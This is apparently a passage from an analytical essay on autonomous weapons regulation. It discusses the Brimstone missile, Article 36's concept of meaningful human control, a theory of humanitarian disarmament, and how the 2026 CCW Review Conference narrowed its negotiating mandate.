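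Sari mentions three ways to deal with the remaining duty: the weapon can hand control back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off any attack that would require a judgment it cannot make. The radar-guided Brimstone does something like the third when it finds no match and destroys itself. But Sari would want it to break off when an attack would also harm nearby civilians, which would require detecting them.

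### Article 36 turns the question around

Before the Geneva meeting of May 2014, Article 36, the British organisation behind the term "meaningful human control", cited the brief in a memorandum to delegates and quoted Marsh on the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The memorandum describes the Brimstone's search in nearly the same words as the brief and concludes that, once launched, such weapons "operate autonomously".

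Yet Article 36 did not accept Marsh's conclusion. The same memorandum states that fully autonomous weapons "have not yet been deployed and used". It treats the Brimstone as an example of how people control a weapon that chooses its own target, in this case through the target profile, the area the weapon searches and the time it spends searching. When the area is small and the search is short, a commander can know what else is there and predict what the missile will hit. The prediction becomes less reliable as either grows, even if the missile and its software stay the same.

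This avoids much of the trouble with thresholds, because campaigners can ask the British government how large an area the Brimstone may search, and for how long, without first establishing whether the missile is autonomous. Article 36 wanted governments to answer such questions about weapons they already owned. It warned that without tight limits, governments would allow wider areas and longer searches as the technology improved. It also asked what else might match a target profile. Its example was the sensor-fused weapon, which targets vehicles by their heat and might hit a school bus or a tractor instead of an armoured vehicle. Neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects could match the profiles.

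But the new question is also a matter of degree. Article 36 gave no figures for area or time, so "meaningful" could become as contentious as "autonomous". It also wanted human control over each "individual attack" but left the boundaries of an attack for later discussion. If the Libyan salvo of 24 missiles was one attack, the crews controlled it by deciding to strike the convoy, but if each missile was a separate attack, nobody chose its target.

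### A convoy and a box under the 2026 text

Under paragraph 25 of the 2026 report, a stored target profile does not exempt a weapon unless people have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Before the Group of Governmental Experts adopted the report, In den Bosch explained for the record what the second phrase meant. According to the United Nations transcript, it refers to a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. It does not cover a category of targets within which the system itself determines what to attack. The transcript is machine-made and not an official record, so his exact words may have differed. He asked whether any delegation wanted to speak, and none objected to this reading.

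The exception applies if a crew sees eight tanks on a road, decides to attack them and fires a salvo of Brimstones. The crew has identified a particular formation, so the tanks are a specific group, even though the missiles determine which one hits which tank. If the crew has only a report that enemy tanks are probably somewhere in a valley, and fires after defining a box around it, the exception does not apply. Nobody has identified a formation in that case, and "tanks in the valley" is a category within which the missile finds its own target.

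In an awkward intermediate case, the crew might identify the eight tanks but define a box that also contains a farm with an old armoured vehicle in the yard. They have determined a group, but the missile is programmed only with a profile and a box, so it may attack the vehicle in the yard. The exception makes sense only if the crew confine the search tightly enough that the group and the possible targets are practically the same, which is close to the condition in the American directive.

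But the characterization depends on capability, and the missile is the same over the road and over the valley. If capability alone decides, the Brimstone is a lethal autonomous weapon system in both cases, because it can search a designated area for targets whether or not the crew use that function. The exception would then apply only to weapons that can attack only what a person has selected, such as a laser-guided missile with no search mode.

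On the other reading, the exception depends on the particular attack, so the same missile can be an autonomous weapon on one sortie but not another. The chair's example supports this, since nobody can know whether "personnel" have identified a formation until there is an attack to plan. This reading would suit rules about how crews use weapons but would be awkward for governments that must review a weapon's legality before anyone has fired it.

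The capability reading seems better for classifying the Brimstone, because the chair stated the test so broadly. The difference between the road and the valley would then matter for judging whether the crew had enough control, which is how Article 36 used the example in 2014. On this reading, Marsh was right about the missile, and a government would have to remove the radar search to change the missile's classification, since ordering crews to fire only at formations they had identified would not be enough.

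## Advice to campaigners on what a ban should cover

If the Brimstone is an autonomous weapon, campaigners must decide whether to ask the British government to give it up. Marsh approached that decision using what he called a pragmatic theory of humanitarian disarmament, meaning arms control intended to reduce human suffering rather than manage relations between great powers.

### Stigma and military need

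Marsh thinks that a successful campaign for a humanitarian treaty must stigmatise the weapon by showing that it causes unacceptable harm, particularly to civilians, and must persuade governments that they do not need it. The campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did both. Campaigners told the public that these weapons keep killing civilians long after the fighting ends. They told governments that alternatives existed, that the weapons' planned role had disappeared, or that using them was so abhorrent that it was counterproductive.

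Marsh gives nuclear weapons as a counterexample. He writes that no sensible person doubts what they would do to civilians, yet the nuclear states keep them because those states still consider them necessary. He expects no nuclear disarmament until their governments consider the weapons militarily useless.

Marsh introduces the theory with the words "in the experience of this author" and offers little other support for it. He had studied weapons governance for more than a decade, which gives the theory some support, but two successes and one failure, chosen by someone who already holds the theory, cannot show that both conditions are necessary. Stigma and military need also overlap more than he suggests. The argument that a weapon is too abhorrent to be worth using concerns military need, but it works only if the weapon is already stigmatized.

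Later events allow a better test. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it came into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it or given up its arsenal. Marsh was therefore wrong if success means getting a treaty, but right if it means getting states to give up their weapons. I think the fairest reading is that a government joins a ban once it believes that it can do without the weapon itself, which was easy for most of the 122 because they had no nuclear weapons. The mine and cluster munition treaties, which the United States, Russia and China never joined, fit this reading too.

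Some governments have also changed their minds. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia and cited it as a military threat. Their judgement of military need had changed, and they did not argue that mines had become safer for civilians. The withdrawals support Marsh's view that this judgement matters, but he writes as if campaigners had to win the argument only once. Most members have stayed in both treaties, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists a meeting on cluster munitions in Laos among the main disarmament events of that autumn.

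### How far the mine ban is a model

Marsh treats mines and cluster munitions as examples to follow, but the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer were more doubtful. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2020), they compared the Campaign with earlier efforts against blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions, and concluded that campaigners had modelled their strategy on past successes without adapting it to autonomous weapons. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a missile, a drone or a ship, so a ban on autonomous weapons, unlike a ban on mines, has no single kind of object to prohibit.

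The comparison with mines is also weak on both of Marsh's conditions, stigma and military need. Campaigners against mines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs. In 2014, campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly had to describe harm that had not happened yet, and Marsh says almost nothing about how they could create a stigma without victims. Many armies had come to see anti-personnel mines as an old weapon of limited value, whereas they expect autonomy to become more useful.

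Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that regulation is so hard to achieve through the CCW because autonomous weapons have military value and because regulating them requires new diplomatic language. He still thinks regulation is imperative, because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. One strategic risk, which he credits the physicist Jürgen Altmann with describing first, is that machines act and react so fast that two opponents who both have them would feel strong pressure to attack quickly. This suggests a way around Marsh's second condition, since a government that believes autonomous weapons are useful could still agree to limit them for fear of what will happen when its rivals have them too. Much nuclear arms control has worked this way, but unlike the mine ban, this approach depends on rivals joining.

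Marsh saw one advantage in acting early, because it is hard to argue that a weapon is militarily essential when nobody has developed it. He doesn't mention the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which would have been his best example. That advantage has shrunk since he wrote. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

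### The choice of scope

The theory implies that campaigners face a dilemma over scope. If they define autonomous weapons widely, they will need "considerable effort" to explain why missiles already in service are not essential. But governments can sign a ban without giving anything up if its definition is as narrow as the UK Ministry of Defence's.

Marsh mentions the option of defining autonomy widely and exempting certain systems that cross the threshold. He calls this a loophole and says that creating it would be a difficult decision, but doesn't say what he would decide. He comes closest to a recommendation when he says the Campaign should balance a wide scope against the interests of "likely State supporters". The phrase implies that campaigners need not accommodate every government. An exemption is worth making only if it brings in a government that would otherwise stay out. Norway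 is a plausible case. Its diplomats had led the negotiations on cluster munitions, and the Joint Strike Missile, one of Marsh's examples, is Norwegian.

The negotiators of the cluster munition treaty had already made such a compromise. Article 2 excludes a weapon with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each of them weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Germany, France and Sweden could therefore join the treaty and keep artillery shells that release two sensor-guided submunitions over armoured vehicles. These shells are exempt partly because their submunitions can find their own targets, which is the same ability that worries opponents of autonomous weapons.

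Still, that exemption had a reason. A shell with two submunitions that destroy themselves should leave far fewer unexploded bombs than one that scatters hundreds, and unexploded bombs were a large part of the case for the ban. That reasoning would not support exempting autonomous weapons already in service, because being in service in 2014 does not make a missile less dangerous. Such an exemption would also be hard to police. If Britain gave an exempt missile new software that let it search a larger area, other governments would have to decide whether the exemption still applied.

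A better exemption would use criteria connected to the harm, such as what the weapon may attack and how long it may search. Negotiators who set such criteria would be writing rules for the use of autonomous weapons rather than a loophole.

### From a ban to prohibitions and limits

The Campaign originally called for a ban but later moved in this direction. By November 2019, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, it was proposing a treaty covering all weapons that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor data. The treaty would prohibit some of them and require meaningful human control over the use of the rest. The Campaign now wants to prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target people. In 2021, the ICRC recommended much the same structure, which would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and limit the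 rest.

This eases Marsh's dilemma considerably, because the definition no longer decides which weapons a government has to give up. The Brimstone missile would fall within the treaty, but Britain could probably keep it because its target profiles are of vehicles. Britain would have to restrict where and for how long the missile searches. Campaigners would need to persuade the Ministry of Defence that it can fight within those restrictions, which is easier than persuading it that the missile is useless.

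France offers some evidence that this works. It builds the Exocet, another of Marsh's examples, yet it was among 50 states that asked in October 2026 for negotiations on binding rules, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. France would be unlikely to make the same request if the treaty were going to ban the Exocet.

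Part of the dilemma recurs in drawing the line between prohibited and regulated weapons. A missile that identifies a tank by its radar signature is targeting an object, though it will kill the crew inside. The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people is clear enough for tanks, but less clear for a drone that looks for motorcycles or rifles. A government that wants to keep a weapon has a strong incentive to describe its target as an object.

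The new position also makes other parts of campaigning harder. Campaigners will struggle to stigmatise a type of weapon if they accept that armies may keep most examples of it. Inspectors cannot easily find out how large a search area a pilot set before launch, whereas they can watch an army destroy its mines. In May 2014, Marsh and Sandvik worried that new inventions would overtake detailed regulations, and this concern applies more to this treaty than to a simple ban. I would still expect more governments with modern arsenals to sign it.

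### What the weapons look like

Stigma depends partly on what people picture, and Marsh thought they were picturing the wrong thing. The Campaign had concentrated on platforms, such as unmanned aircraft and ground robots, that would one day fire without a human deciding when, whereas the Brimstone looks like any other missile.

Marsh saw the same pattern in civilian life. People got phones that accept spoken instructions and recommend music, machines that clean a room, and cars that brake for a cyclist, rather than the humanoid robots that science-fiction writers had imagined taking over everyday tasks. He expected weapons to develop similarly, with sensors and software doing one limited job at a time. Campaigners would therefore have to rouse the public against "a heterogeneous array" of devices that don't look much alike, and he did not suggest how they could do this.

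The name "killer robots" has lasted and keeps the subject in the headlines, but journalists have to correct the impression it gives. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, published in November 2026, explains that such weapons do not necessarily look like the robots of science fiction. The page also carries a photograph of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

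The newer label "AI weapons" is also imprecise. As The Jerusalem Post points out, some autonomous weapons do not rely on artificial intelligence, and some weapons that use it cannot attack without a person's authorisation. Most readers today would not call the Brimstone's radar matching AI.

Drones have probably given campaigners a better image than Marsh could have offered them. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, attributes the call for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. People have seen drones on the news and know that they kill. But a person steers many of them by remote control, so the public may now be picturing a weapon that is real but often not autonomous.

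### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide their next step at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the Group of Governmental Experts' September report a good enough basis for negotiations, although it thought the report did not reflect all the progress made.

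In October, 50 states led by Ireland asked for negotiations. They included France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, but not Britain. They wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the *Guardian* report, the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law.

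Support grew once the conference began. On 18 November the ICRC warned states that they had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the Campaign's count at the halfway point. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, gives a similar figure of around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The convention has 128 members, so roughly three-quarters of them may have been in favour, which was not enough under the consensus rule.

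Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. He writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and delegates did the final drafting behind closed doors, so parts of his account are second-hand. The main stages were these:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
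- By Thursday evening, the main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with nothing about whether it would be binding.
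- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's delegates reportedly insisted on the last two changes, having said that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The phrase they objected to closely resembles the title of the treaty they were meeting under, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". The phrase also describes the treaty structure the Campaign had adopted, which bans some weapons and limits the others.

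The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Its members have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, and they left open whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, ABC News reported. The Campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat who attended told AFP that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that it "remains a possibility".

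Marsh expected scope to be among the hardest questions, but in November the CCW's members were divided over whether to negotiate binding rules. His point about military need explains this better than his point about definitions. ABC News describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop these weapons, and agreeing on a definition would not change that. He also assumed that campaigners needed a coalition of willing states, but in the CCW they need every member to agree.

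The states that banned mines and cluster munitions got around this by negotiating outside the CCW, and Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. Russia and the United States would presumably stay away, as the nuclear powers did from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons. The question of what a ban should cover would then become urgent again for countries such as France and Germany, which own advanced missiles and would have to obey whatever they signed.
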